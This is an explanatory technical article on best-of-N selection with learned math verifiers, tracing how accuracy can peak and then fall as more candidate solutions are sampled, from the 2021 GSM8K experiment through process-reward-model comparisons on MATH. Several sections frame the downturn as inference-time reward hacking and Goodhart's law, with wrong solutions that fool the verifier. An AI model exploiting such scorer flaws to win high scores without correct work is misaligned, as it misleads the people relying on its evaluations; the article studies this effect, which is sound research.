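# When more samples lower accuracy: best-of-N curves for learned math verifiers, 2021 to 2025

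## How does a verifier pick a solution, and what makes the accuracy curve rise or fall?

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model, called the generator, writes N separate solutions to the same problem. A second trained model, the verifier, scores each solution, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Mathematics suits the method because a program can check a final answer against a key. Generating more solutions improves accuracy at first, but can eventually lower it. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reports that accuracy on grade-school problems rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. Some later experiments found that the decline began at a much smaller N, while others found no decline.

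The selection curve plots best-of-N accuracy against N. Its peak is its highest point, if that point lies inside the range of N tested. A downturn is a fall in accuracy from the peak to the largest N tested. A curve that stops rising without a measurable fall has reached a plateau.

### One problem, four solutions

*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical grade-school problem. Andy walks 50 metres from home to school, then later walks back home and on to the market, covering 140 metres in all. How far is the market from his house? Walking to school and back takes 100 metres, so the market is 40 metres away. One of the paper's two sample solutions makes the easy mistake of leaving out the walk home, subtracting 50 from 140 to get 90.

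Suppose the generator writes four solutions to a problem whose correct answer is 40, and the verifier scores each one (the scores here are invented). One solution ends in 90 and scores 0.92. Two end in 40 and score 0.88 and 0.61. The last adds where it should subtract, ends in 190 and scores 0.15. Best-of-4 returns the solution with the highest score, so its answer is 90, which the grader marks wrong. The grader checks only the final answer, so it would accept a solution that reached 40 through two mistakes that cancel out.

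The right answer was among the solutions in this example, so the problem counts toward coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions is right. Cobbe and colleagues call this test@N, and other papers call it pass@N. No method that picks among the N solutions can score higher than coverage. Majority voting, the usual baseline, ignores the verifier and returns the most common final answer. Here that is 40, so voting succeeds where the verifier failed. The reverse can easily happen on a hard problem, since a right answer that appears once in a hundred solutions will never win a vote but may well get the verifier's top score. Cobbe and colleagues also tried combining the two methods by taking a majority vote among only the solutions the verifier ranked highest.

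### What the verifier learns to score

An outcome verifier learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is right. Cobbe and colleagues trained one by having the generator write 100 solutions to each training problem and marking each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. These labels take almost no effort to produce, but some are false positives, in which flawed reasoning happened to reach the right number, and the verifier learns from those too.

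A step-level verifier learns from labels on individual steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), human labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. Step-level verifiers are commonly called process reward models (PRMs), and outcome verifiers are called outcome reward models (ORMs). "Reward model" on its own usually means a scorer trained on which of two replies people preferred, often without a specific focus on mathematics.

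A step-level verifier scores each step, but best-of-N needs a single number for each solution. Three common rules are to multiply the step scores, take the lowest, or take the last. The choice of rule can change which solution is selected. For example, suppose one solution has four steps that each score 0.9, and another has three steps that score 0.98, 0.75 and 0.97. The products are 0.66 and 0.71, so multiplication selects the three-step solution, as does the last-step rule, while the minimum selects the four-step one. Multiplication also penalises length, because every extra step that scores below 1 lowers the product. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) compares multiplication with the geometric mean, which removes the effect of the number of steps, and notes that selecting a different solution doesn't necessarily change the final answer.

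The rule for combining step scores often matters little. When Lightman and colleagues chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, accuracy stayed between 77.4% and 78.2% whether they used the product or the minimum of the step scores, and whether they counted neutral steps as positive or negative. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), average accuracies under the last-step and product rules were within about a point of each other at N = 8.

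The source of the step labels does seem to matter. Human labels mark whether each step is correct, so the product of the step scores estimates the chance that every step is. Monte Carlo labelling, which costs less, has the generator finish the solution many times from a given step and records how often it reaches the right answer. A score learned from such labels is a forecast for the whole solution. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that multiplying these forecasts, so that four of 0.9 become 0.66, makes no sense. In its experiments, the last-step score clearly beat the product for verifiers trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product did better for verifiers trained on human labels or another language model's judgements. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) also found the last step best with Monte Carlo labels, and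 adds that a step-level verifier read only at its last step in effect acts as an outcome verifier. Two selection curves for "a PRM" may therefore describe different kinds of selector.

### The test problems

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school math problems that Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021, with about 7,500 problems for training and somewhat more than 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that a little under 2% of the problems are faulty or ambiguous, which matters once accuracies reach the high nineties.

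MATH is a dataset of competition problems in five difficulty levels, originally split into 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 of the test problems into the training set to get more training data. The remaining 500, chosen uniformly at random, form the test set now called MATH-500.

Two American school competitions also appear as test sets. The AMC is a multiple-choice contest, with the AMC 10 and AMC 12 for different age groups. Its top scorers are invited to take the AIME, a harder exam with fifteen questions, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as the answer. With so few questions, one more correct answer raises the score on a year's paper by almost seven percentage points.

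### How a peak can arise

It takes very little to produce a peak. Suppose each sample for some problem is right with probability p. With probability d it is a decoy, meaning a wrong solution whose score beats that of every right one. In all other cases it is wrong and ranks below the right solutions. Best-of-N then succeeds if the N samples include at least one right solution and no decoy. The chance of no decoy is (1 − d)^N, but that includes the batches with no right solution either, whose chance is (1 − d − p)^N. Subtracting gives

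accuracy at N = (1 − d)^N − (1 − d − p)^N.

With p = 0.2 and d = 0.005, one sample in five is right and one in two hundred is a decoy:

| N | Best-of-N accuracy | Coverage | Chance of at least one decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 65.8% | 67.2% | 2.5% |
| 17 | 89.8% | 97.7% | 8.2% |
| 50 | 77.8% | 100.0% | 22.2% |
| 100 | 60.6% | 100.0% | 39.4% |
| 400 | 13.5% | 100.0% | 86.5% |

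Accuracy peaks at N = 17. An extra sample helps if it is right and the first N samples include neither a right solution nor a decoy, which has probability p(1 − d − p)^N. It hurts if it is a decoy and the system would otherwise have returned a right solution, which has probability d times the current accuracy. Going from 16 samples to 17, the gain is 0.51 percentage points and the loss is 0.45. Going from 17 to 18, the gain is 0.40 and the loss is still 0.45. After that, the gain shrinks quickly because almost every batch already contains a right solution, while each new sample is still just as likely to be a decoy.

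Making decoys ten times rarer moves the peak only from N = 17 to N = 27, but accuracy then falls much less, to 95% at N = 100 instead of 61%. In this model, at least, the location of the peak is therefore a poor guide to how often the verifier makes serious errors.

The fall depends on the fact that best-of-N ranks. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, distinguish ranking from verification that accepts or rejects each candidate by itself, as unit tests do for a program. A system of that sort can sample until something passes. Its accuracy can never exceed the share of passing solutions that are right, however long it runs. If right solutions and decoys both pass and nothing else does, that share is 0.2/0.205, or 97.6%, and the curve levels off there. Under ranking, one decoy beats any number of right solutions and accuracy eventually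 goes to zero. (The curves that Stroebl and colleagues show bending down are for code, and the bend comes from charging a cost for each wrong program returned.)

### Why an average can hide the fall

Published selection curves average over hundreds of problems that differ a lot. Suppose half the problems in a benchmark are easy, with p = 0.5, and half are hard, with p = 0.01, and d is 0.001 for both. Between N = 10 and N = 100, accuracy on the easy half drops from 99% to 90%. Accuracy on the hard half rises from 9% to 57%, because with more attempts the generator is more likely to produce at least one correct solution. The average rises from 54% to 74%, so a reader who saw only the average would conclude that the verifier has no trouble with large N.

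Lightman and colleagues split their results by difficulty and found that the outcome verifier's accuracy on the easiest fifth of the problems fell slightly as N grew.

The average can also change direction more than once. If the easy problems have p = 0.5 and many decoys (d = 0.05), and the hard ones have p = 0.01 and no decoys, the average reaches 41% at N = 4, falls to 23% around N = 40, and then rises again, passing its old peak somewhere beyond N = 160. An experimenter who stopped at N = 64 would correctly report a large drop over that range but miss the later recovery.

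### The general rule

Real scores do not sort themselves into decoys and the rest. The same reasoning still works for any verifier if one replaces scores by ranks. For a given problem, let u be the share of the generator's possible solutions that score lower than a particular one, so that u = 0.99 means the top 1%. Let Q(u) be the chance that a solution at that level is right. A solution at level u wins if the other N − 1 samples all fall below it, which has probability u^(N−1), and any of the N samples can be the winner. Leaving ties aside, this gives

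accuracy at N = ∫ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) sets up the problem in these terms. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) credits that paper for the setup, uses the identity to work out when a curve can fall, and also looks for downturns in real pools of solutions. For a whole benchmark, Q is the average of the Qs of its problems. In the decoy model, Q is 0 up to u = 0.795, 1 from there to 0.995, and 0 above that, and the integral reproduces the earlier formula.

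As N grows, the weight N u^(N−1) concentrates on the highest scores. At N = 64, about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. Accuracy at N therefore depends roughly on the top 1/N of the scores, and a fault confined to a smaller fraction at the top has little effect. Gui and colleagues show that changing Q only within the top fraction δ can change accuracy by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N. For a fault in the top 0.5%, this limit is 0.5 percentage points at N = 1, 8 points at N = 17 and 39 points at N = 100. A verifier can therefore do very well on a test of average ranking quality and still fail at large N.

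The identity also gives the effect of one more sample. Adding it changes accuracy by

∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u),

where dQ is the small change in Q at each level. The factor u^N is the chance that the best sample so far lies below level u, and 1 − u is the chance that the new one lies above it, so the new sample collects whatever change in Q lies between the old winner and itself. If Q never decreases, no extra sample can lower expected accuracy. A downturn therefore requires a stretch of scores, near the top when N is large, over which a higher score means a lower chance of being right. The converse does not hold, as a small dip in Q may leave the curve rising throughout.

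A curve that rises up to the largest N tested may still fall at larger N. Gui and colleagues prove that Q can always be changed in a thin enough slice at the top so that the tested part of the curve stays almost the same, but accuracy returns to the level of a single random sample as N goes to infinity.

Khalaf and colleagues compare the fall in accuracy to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item most. They list four possible shapes for the curve: steady rise, steady fall, rise then fall, and fall then rise. The list is complete only if Q changes direction at most once, which is not the case for the mixture of easy and hard problems above.

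However, the winner's curse alone does not guarantee that accuracy falls. Suppose the score is true quality plus an error independent of quality. Gui and colleagues show that if the errors follow a bell curve, neither Q nor accuracy ever decreases. Errors with somewhat thicker tails (their example is the Laplace distribution) give a plateau. The top scores stop indicating quality only if very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve, and accuracy then gradually returns to that of a single sample.

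Best-of-N does worse when the verifier's errors depend on a solution's quality. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for right solutions, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for wrong ones. Right solutions score higher on average, but a given wrong solution is about 1,500 times as likely as a given right one to score near 6. Because best-of-N picks the highest score, with enough samples it becomes less accurate than choosing at random.

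### Reading a curve off a fixed pool

Researchers usually generate one pool of M solutions per problem, score each solution once, and use the pool to work out what best-of-N would have returned for each N on the plot. Hardly anyone generates fresh solutions for every N. The simplest way to use the pool is to draw N solutions from it at random, take the top-scoring one, repeat this several times and average the results. Hosseini and colleagues object that this method is noisy and takes a lot of computation, and they give an exact formula instead.

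Sort the pool from highest to lowest score, and let a_r be 1 if the solution at rank r is right and 0 if it is wrong. The solution at rank r wins a draw of N if it is in the draw and the other N − 1 all come from the M − r solutions below it. Writing C(m, n) for the number of ways to choose n things from m, and counting it as zero when n is larger than m,

accuracy at N = [C(M−1, N−1)·a_1 + C(M−2, N−1)·a_2 + … + C(0, N−1)·a_M] / C(M, N).

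(In the V-STaR paper N is the size of the pool and k the size of the draw.) Andy's four solutions, from the top score down, were wrong, right, right, wrong:

- N = 1: two of the four solutions are right, so accuracy is 0.5.
- N = 2: there are six pairs. The top solution wins three of them and is wrong. The second wins two and the third wins one, both right. That makes 3/6 = 0.5.
- N = 3: of the four triples, the top solution wins three. The second wins the remaining one, so accuracy is 0.25.
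- N = 4: the top solution always wins, and accuracy is 0.

The formula assumes that no two solutions have the same score, but verifiers do produce ties. In the worked example in *V-STaR*, which draws four solutions from ten, a wrong solution and a right one share a score of 0.2. Taking them in the printed order gives 68.1%, and averaging over the two possible orders gives 69.5%. Gui and colleagues average over tied solutions, which is equivalent to breaking ties at random.

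The estimator is older than *V-STaR*. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on answering questions with a web browser, used it to predict how people would rate best-of-N answers, with a second reward model's score instead of correctness. The paper also explains that the estimate is unbiased because any N solutions from the pool are a fair sample of N from the generator, so each possible draw has the right expected value, and so does the average over all draws.

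Hosseini and colleagues describe the estimate as having no variance, which is true only of the random redrawing that the formula removes. The pool is still one random sample of solutions, and the benchmark is a limited set of problems. The draws also overlap more as N approaches M. At N = M only one draw is possible, so each problem contributes a single success or failure, as Andy's did. The pool therefore supplies the least independent evidence per problem at the right-hand end of a selection curve, where a downturn would show.

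## What did the first GSM8K experiment find in 2021?

Cobbe and colleagues found the peak at 400 samples in a side experiment. They mainly wanted to improve a language model's mathematical reasoning with fewer resources than a larger model would need. At OpenAI, they used two versions of GPT-3, the company's language model at the time, with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Training on worked solutions helped, but accuracy rose too slowly with model size. Extrapolating that trend, they estimated that a model would need about 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the GSM8K test problems, roughly 57,000 times as many as the larger GPT-3.

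### Training the generator and the verifier

The researchers first fine-tuned the generator on the roughly 7,500 training problems and their human-written solutions. They stopped after two epochs, or passes through the data, because longer training reduced coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. When they trained a 6-billion-parameter model for 100 epochs, the accuracy of a single guess kept improving almost throughout, but coverage at 100 samples peaked within the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. Long training made the model overconfident, so its hundred attempts at a problem covered fewer and fewer approaches. That limits the accuracy any verifier can reach and gives it less varied examples to learn from.

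Cobbe and colleagues then built the verifier's training data by sampling 100 solutions to each training problem, about 750,000 in all, and labelling each solution by its final answer. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word. At 0, the setting they used for single guesses, the model always takes the most likely word, while at higher settings repeated attempts differ.

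Cobbe and colleagues then trained the verifier on the labelled solutions for one epoch. It started as a copy of the generator, with two extra parameters that shift and rescale the model's output for a reserved token (a token is a word or piece of a word) to estimate the chance that the solution is right. The verifier makes this estimate after every token, and training moves each estimate towards 1 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones. Half of the training mix was ordinary text prediction on the original worked solutions, because Cobbe and colleagues reasoned that a verifier with a better grasp of the language would be better at telling solutions apart.

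At test time they ran best-of-100, again at temperature 0.7.

GPT-3 often made arithmetic mistakes, so the models also learned to write each calculation in a special notation, and a program filled in the result. This calculator had bugs and failed on roughly 1% of model samples, according to the notes to OpenAI's *grade-school-math*, the public release of the data and code. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that the bugs lowered their reported accuracies by less than 1% in most experiments.

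The fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter model answered 20.6% of problems correctly with a single guess. When a verifier of the same size chose among 100 solutions, the small model slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter one. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, a small group of 9- to 12-year-olds scored 60% on a test drawn from the dataset, and the new system scored 55% on the same problems.

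### The peak at 400 solutions

Cobbe and colleagues kept the 6-billion-parameter models and the verifiers trained on 100 solutions per problem, and varied only the number of solutions sampled at test time. Accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem and fell beyond that.

The paper's text gives no accuracy for N = 100, the peak or any larger N, so the height of the peak and the depth of the downturn appear only in the plot. The largest N in the text is 3,200, from a companion experiment on voting. At that N, the whole test set requires more than three million solutions, over four times as many as the verifier was trained on.

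The plot's caption mentions neither repeated runs nor error bars. The captions for the fine-tuning results and for the main comparison between fine-tuning and verification do give a mean and standard deviation over three runs, except for the 175-billion-parameter verifier, which was trained only once. The paper uses the plural "verifiers" when describing the selection curve, so the curve may be an average over several, but the paper doesn't give a count.

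Without those details, it is hard to judge how strong the evidence for the downturn is. With somewhat more than 1,000 test problems and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error of a single point on the curve is about 1.5 percentage points. Comparing two points on the same curve is more precise because both use the same problems, so only problems whose outcome changes affect the comparison. For example, if accuracy on 1,000 problems fell by two percentage points because 60 problems went from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right, the standard error of the fall would be one point, and the evidence would be borderline. If the same fall came from 30 problems going from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. Neither standard error includes the variation between separately trained verifiers.

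Cobbe and colleagues said little about the downturn, probably because it did not affect their main results. They used 100 solutions almost everywhere else because this "captures most of the benefits of verification" with modest computation. Reaching the peak requires generating and scoring four times as many solutions to get the rest of the gain.

Results at N = 100 also provide little evidence about the scores that matter at N = 3,200, so a verifier could do well at 100 solutions and still have a serious fault in its highest scores. The winner among 400 solutions comes, on average, from the top quarter of a percent of the generator's output by verifier score. If accuracy really falls beyond N = 400, then over some range of very high scores, a higher score must mean a lower chance of being right. Suppose the verifier's ranking fails only in the top 1/3,200 of the scores. By the limit that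 Gui and colleagues derived, this can change accuracy by at most 3 percentage points at N = 100, but by as much as 63 points at N = 3,200.

### Voting among the highest-ranked solutions

The companion experiment tested majority voting among the k highest-ranked solutions, for different values of k. This is ordinary best-of-N when k = 1 and plain majority voting when k = N.

With 100 solutions per problem, the best results came from letting only the top 3 to 5 vote. With 3,200 solutions, they came from letting the top 30 or so vote. The best share of voters therefore fell from between 3% and 5% of the pool to about 1%.

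The top-ranked solution was therefore not the best choice at either size. Even at N = 100, where the selection curve was still rising, the answer that a few top-ranked solutions agreed on was right more often than the answer of the one ranked first. The verifier was already ranking some wrong solutions first before N reached 400, but up to that point the gains from extra solutions outweighed these errors.

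In the decoy model, a small vote can help. If 20% of samples are right and 0.5% are decoys, wrong solutions that outscore every right one, best-of-100 succeeds 60.6% of the time. A vote among the top three solutions fails only if at least two are decoys, which raises accuracy to 91.0%, and a vote among the top five raises it to 98.6%. These figures assume the worst case, in which all decoys for a problem share the same wrong answer. A somewhat larger vote would do better in this model, because about 20 of the 100 solutions are right.

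Real benchmarks also contain problems that few of the sampled solutions get right, and on these a larger vote lowers accuracy. Suppose only one of the 100 solutions is right and the verifier ranks it first. Best-of-100 returns that solution, but a vote among the top five picks a wrong answer if two of the other four agree. A larger k protects against an occasional wrong top-ranked solution on easier problems but loses rare right answers on harder ones, and the best k balances these effects.

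It also makes sense that the best k was about 30 at N = 3,200. Those 30 solutions are roughly the top 1% by score, which is also where the winner of a typical best-of-100 draw would rank. The vote therefore picks the most common answer among about 30 solutions ranked about as high as the one best-of-100 would return, while best-of-3,200 relies on a single solution from the top 0.03%.

These results do not require the top-ranked solutions to be unusual. Voting would also help if the verifier's scores were merely noisy, because pooling several good candidates makes the result depend less on any one score. Cobbe and colleagues report which number of voting solutions, k, worked best but not the resulting accuracies, so it is unclear whether a vote at 3,200 solutions did better than a vote at 100, or than best-of-400.

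### Did adversarial solutions cause the fall?

Cobbe and colleagues attribute the downturn to "the risk of finding adversarial solutions that fool the verifier", which eventually outweighs the benefits of search. They say the curve suggests this, but they did not test it separately. They measured how often the top-ranked solution had the right final answer. If that share falls after 400 samples, more problems went from a right top-ranked solution to a wrong one than the reverse. Wrong solutions must have fooled the verifier in that weak sense, but this only restates the downturn and doesn't explain it.

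An "adversarial" input is usually one that someone has built to make a model fail. Nobody built these solutions for that purpose, and the generator wrote them without access to the verifier's scores. The claim must be that some wrong solutions have a feature that earns a high score without making the answer right, and that a large enough search will find them.

Given Gui and colleagues' result, independent Gaussian noise in the scores cannot explain the drop in accuracy, but errors that depend on a solution's content could. Adversarial solutions would produce such errors, but so would several more ordinary mistakes.

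The paper does not report any inspection of the solutions selected at large N, though this is the obvious check. It would have been quick, because each percentage point of the downturn corresponds to a net change of only ten to fifteen test problems.

The paper's closest evidence about what the verifier ranks first among 3,200 solutions is an appendix in which Cobbe and colleagues show five hand-picked solutions with the verifier's estimate at each token. In one of them, the generator makes a mistake at the second step, subtracting 400 from the price of a diamond jewel instead of a gold one, and the verifier still rates the solution as correct. They comment that verifiers occasionally confuse which quantity belongs to which thing. However, they chose this example to illustrate an error, and both the generator and the verifier had 175 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about solutions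 from a much smaller model.

Two other examples in the appendix show the verifier giving a low score to a solution with the right final answer. In one, the cause may be an ambiguity between "4 times" and "4 potatoes" in the problem. In the other, the reasoning is faulty, so the low score is arguably deserved, although the grader would have accepted the solution. When solutions with right answers score low, a wrong solution is also more likely to be selected.

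Another possible explanation is that the verifier trained on 100 solutions per problem but had to rank many more at test time. If one solution in 1,000 contained a particular kind of error, the training data would include about 750 examples of it, enough for the verifier to learn to mark it down. An error that occurs once in 100,000 solutions would appear only seven or eight times in training. At test time it would turn up on about 0.4% of the problems at N = 400 and on about 3% at N = 3,200. If the verifier always gave it the top score, this error alone could lower accuracy by a few points, with nearly all of the loss coming after the peak. In that case, training on more solutions might fix the problem, and the downturn would be weak evidence about verifiers in general. Cobbe and colleagues did train some verifiers on 300 solutions per problem for their dropout experiments, but they also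 tested those at 300, which is below the peak.

The verifier's training solutions also came from problems that the generator had already been trained on. The generator had been trained for two passes over the worked solutions to those problems before it produced its own, so its attempts were probably better than they would be on new problems, and perhaps wrong in different ways.

The buggy calculator is a more mundane possible explanation for the drop in accuracy. If it failed in 1% of samples, a pool of 400 solutions would contain about four with a failure, and a pool of 3,200 about 32. When the calculator failed, the generator had to work out the number itself and could get it wrong in otherwise sound reasoning. Such a solution might well score highly, particularly if, as Cobbe and colleagues suspect, verifiers often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics". But the training data presumably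 contained thousands of these failures too, with the wrong answers labelled as wrong, so the verifier had a chance to learn about them. Fixing the calculator raised the accuracy of verification by about 1% with the full training set. Cobbe and colleagues do not report whether it changed the shape of the selection curve.

Faulty or ambiguous problems, which make up 1.7% of the benchmark by the authors' estimate, could also contribute a little to the downturn. If the answer key is wrong, a verifier that gets better at finding sound solutions as N grows will appear to get worse. This could lower measured accuracy by at most 1.7 points, and probably by much less, but even a small effect matters if the downturn is small.

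*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* limits its claim to "this scale", meaning models with 6 billion parameters, and reports no selection curve for the larger model. It also doesn't split the curve by difficulty, so the average may hide an earlier fall in accuracy on the easier problems and a continued rise on the harder ones.

### How later work used the result

The procedure influenced later work more than the finding that accuracy falls when there are too many candidates. By 2024, Hosseini and colleagues could describe the procedure in standard terms, calling the verifier an outcome-supervised reward model and the selection rule best-of-k. They trained their own verifiers the same way, on generated solutions labeled right or wrong. In its announcement, OpenAI explains that the system picks from 100 candidates but does not mention the drop in accuracy.

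The downturn attracted attention because it looks like a clean case of Goodhart's law, an observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Here the measure is the verifier's score, which is supposed to track correctness. Adding solutions to a pool can never lower its highest score, so the winning scores kept rising or stayed level past 400 solutions, even as the share of right answers fell.

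Chris Leong's *Goodhart's Law Example* (2023), a short post on the forum LessWrong, presents the paper as an example of Goodhart's law. Leong quotes the passages on the peak and on voting, praises how clearly they demonstrate the risk of considering too many solutions, and suggests that more experiments like this could be useful for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The post got a modest response, with 27 points and two comments listed on the forum's index page for *Goodhart's Law*. One commenter wondered what the adversarial examples were like, which the paper doesn't describe.

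Cobbe and colleagues introduce voting as a way to increase performance further, and it already helped at 100 solutions, where there was no downturn. Leong describes it less cautiously, as a solution to the downturn.

OpenAI later published its own introduction to the subject, and used other examples. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* recommends best-of-N as a setting for studying the effect because the mathematics is simple. Its examples, WebGPT and summarisation, both use reward models. It measures the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the generator's own distribution. For best-of-N without ties, this is

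ln N − (N − 1)/N,

in units called nats. The value is 3.6 nats at N = 100, 5.0 at N = 400 and 7.1 at N = 3,200. It grows very slowly because each doubling of N adds at most 0.7 nats.

Accuracy with the GSM8K verifier peaked early on this scale. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning (which changes the model itself to earn higher scores) could typically go to around 10 nats before true performance began to fall. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats, 150 times the number at the GSM8K peak. The comparison is loose because the tasks and scorers differ, and OpenAI cautions that reinforcement learning and best-of-N do not get the same benefit from each nat.

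## Did scoring each step remove the decline on competition problems?

The 2021 GSM8K verifier was trained only on whether a solution's final answer was right. Training a verifier on whether each step is right gives it more information, so wrong solutions that look good might mislead it less often. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of verifier on GSM8K and found almost no difference in accuracy. A year later, Lightman and colleagues found a large difference on MATH. They also found a small decline on easy problems, but only for the verifier trained on final answers.

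### A near tie on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter generator on GSM8K's worked solutions and sampled 96 solutions to each of the 1,319 test problems. They trained the outcome verifier much as Cobbe and colleagues had. For the step-level verifier, human annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a step that is wrong or that makes the right answer unreachable unless the solver undoes it. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and all later steps as incorrect.

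Selecting with the outcome verifier gave a wrong final answer on 14.8% of the problems, and selecting with the step-level verifier gave one on 14.1%, a difference of about nine problems. Majority voting was wrong on 22.3%.

A comparison at a single N cannot show whether accuracy peaks. The 96 samples are also well below the 400 at which accuracy peaked in 2021.

The selection rule would also have reduced any decline. Uesato and colleagues added up the verifier's estimated probabilities for all solutions that shared a final answer and chose the answer with the largest total, instead of returning the top-scoring solution. A single wrong solution adds at most 1 to its answer's total, so ten right solutions scored at 0.5 each, with a total of 5, outweigh it. With the fine-tuned generator, this rule was about one percentage point better than taking the top score.

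The two verifiers also had a lot in common. The annotators produced only 1,560 usable labelled solutions, so Uesato and colleagues made the step-level verifier by training the finished outcome verifier further at a very low learning rate. The outcome verifier had already learned a good deal about steps without step labels. Its estimates agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with final-answer labels, the kind it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the final answer internally. They caution that this may not hold in other domains, since flawed reasoning seldom leads to the right answer in mathematics.

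### The comparison on MATH

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI built the generator and both verifiers from the base version of GPT-4, which had been trained only to predict text. They sampled 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems.

The outcome verifier was trained on 100 random solutions to each training problem, or about 1.2 million in all. The step-level verifier was trained on PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human step labels covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, using labels only up to the first mistake in each solution. The two kinds of label therefore give the same information about a correct solution, but for an incorrect one the step labels also show where the first mistake is.

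At the largest N, the results were:

| Selection method | Accuracy at N = 1,860 | Problems solved, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Step-level verifier | 78.2% | 391 |
| Outcome verifier | 72.4% | 362 |
| Majority voting | 69.6% | 348 |

The step-level verifier was ahead at every N, and its lead grew with N. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), concludes from this that the step-level verifier is "much more reliable".

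The choice of test problems is unlikely to explain the final gap of 29 problems, or 5.8 percentage points. Even if exactly one of the two verifiers was right on as many as 100 problems, the standard error of the gap would be about 2 points. It is less clear how much a second training run would change the result. The band of variation in the published plot, which covers N up to 1,000, reflects only differences between random subsets of the same 1,860 solutions.

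The lead could have grown without a fall in the outcome verifier's curve, if that curve rose more slowly. Lightman and colleagues report no fall in either overall curve, even though they tested more than four times the N at which GSM8K accuracy had peaked.

An example in the appendix shows how a large N can help. The generator correctly simplifies tan 100° + 4 sin 100° 0.1% of the time, or in about two of 1,860 solutions, and the step-level verifier ranked a correct solution first.

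Lightman and colleagues also tried weighting votes by the verifier's scores, but this did not noticeably improve on picking the step-level verifier's top-ranked solution. In 2021, a vote among the few highest-ranked solutions had beaten the top-ranked one even at N = 100. The voting rules differ, but this suggests that the step-level verifier's highest scores were more reliable than the 2021 verifier's.

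### The decline on the easiest problems

The appendix also splits the test problems into fifths by how often the generator solves them. On the easiest fifth, the outcome verifier's accuracy "slightly decreases" as N grows, while the step-level verifier's accuracy stays steady on the same solutions. Lightman and colleagues take the decrease as evidence of adversarial examples that fool the outcome verifier, the same explanation Cobbe and colleagues gave for the decline on GSM8K.

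As in the decoy model, a decline should appear first on easy problems, where extra samples add little but can still include a wrong solution that scores higher than every right one.

For example, one problem asks for the average score in a class where 20 students scored 80, eight scored 90 and two scored 100. The generator finds the right answer, 84, 93.5% of the time, which leaves about 120 wrong solutions among 1,860. In one of them, the generator tries a shortcut for adding up the scores, gets a total 20 points too low and answers 83.33. The step-level verifier catches the mistake. A verifier fails on this problem at N = 1,860 only if it ranks one of the wrong solutions above all of the roughly 1,740 right ones.

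Such errors can be very rare and still cause a visible decline. Suppose 95% of samples on the easy problems are right and one in 50,000 is a decoy. Accuracy is then almost 100% at N = 10 and about 96% at N = 1,860. If a fifth of the training problems were equally easy, the outcome verifier would have trained on about 240,000 solutions to them. Only about five of those would have been decoys, too few to learn much from.

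The decline does not show in the overall average because each fifth contains only 100 of the 500 problems. A loss of one percentage point on the easiest fifth lowers the average by 0.2 points. Lightman and colleagues found that extra samples helped most on the hardest fifth, where the gains could easily outweigh such a loss.

This also complicates the comparison with 2021. The outcome verifier's overall curve may have avoided a peak near N = 400 because the verifier was better, or because MATH has many hard problems that still benefit from more samples at that point.

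The evidence for the decline is fairly weak. Lightman and colleagues give no figures for it, and a small fall is hard to read from their plot because the vertical axis runs from 0 to 100%. The last point on the curve, at N = 1,860, uses only one pool of solutions for each of the 100 easy problems. If the verifier's true accuracy on these problems were 98% at every N, the standard deviation of that point across pools would be up to about 1.4 percentage points. A fall of one or two points could therefore be chance, but a fall of five would be hard to explain that way. The scored solutions are public, so anyone can count how many problems changed.

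However, the contrast with the step-level verifier makes grading errors a less likely explanation for the decline. Both verifiers ranked the same solutions, and the same program graded their choices. A wrong answer key, or a grader that rejects an unusual way of writing the right answer, would probably have hurt both.

The outcome verifier can still do better than picking a solution at random even if its accuracy declines as samples are added. On problems where 95% of samples are right, if accuracy fell from 99% with fewer samples to 97% at N = 1,860, the verifier would still beat random choice by 2 percentage points, down from 4.

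### New exam questions

Lightman and colleagues also tested the large verifiers on recent exams, released after the collection of GPT-4's pretraining data, so the model could not have seen the questions. All of these results are at N = 100:

| Exam | Questions | Outcome verifier | Step-level verifier | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
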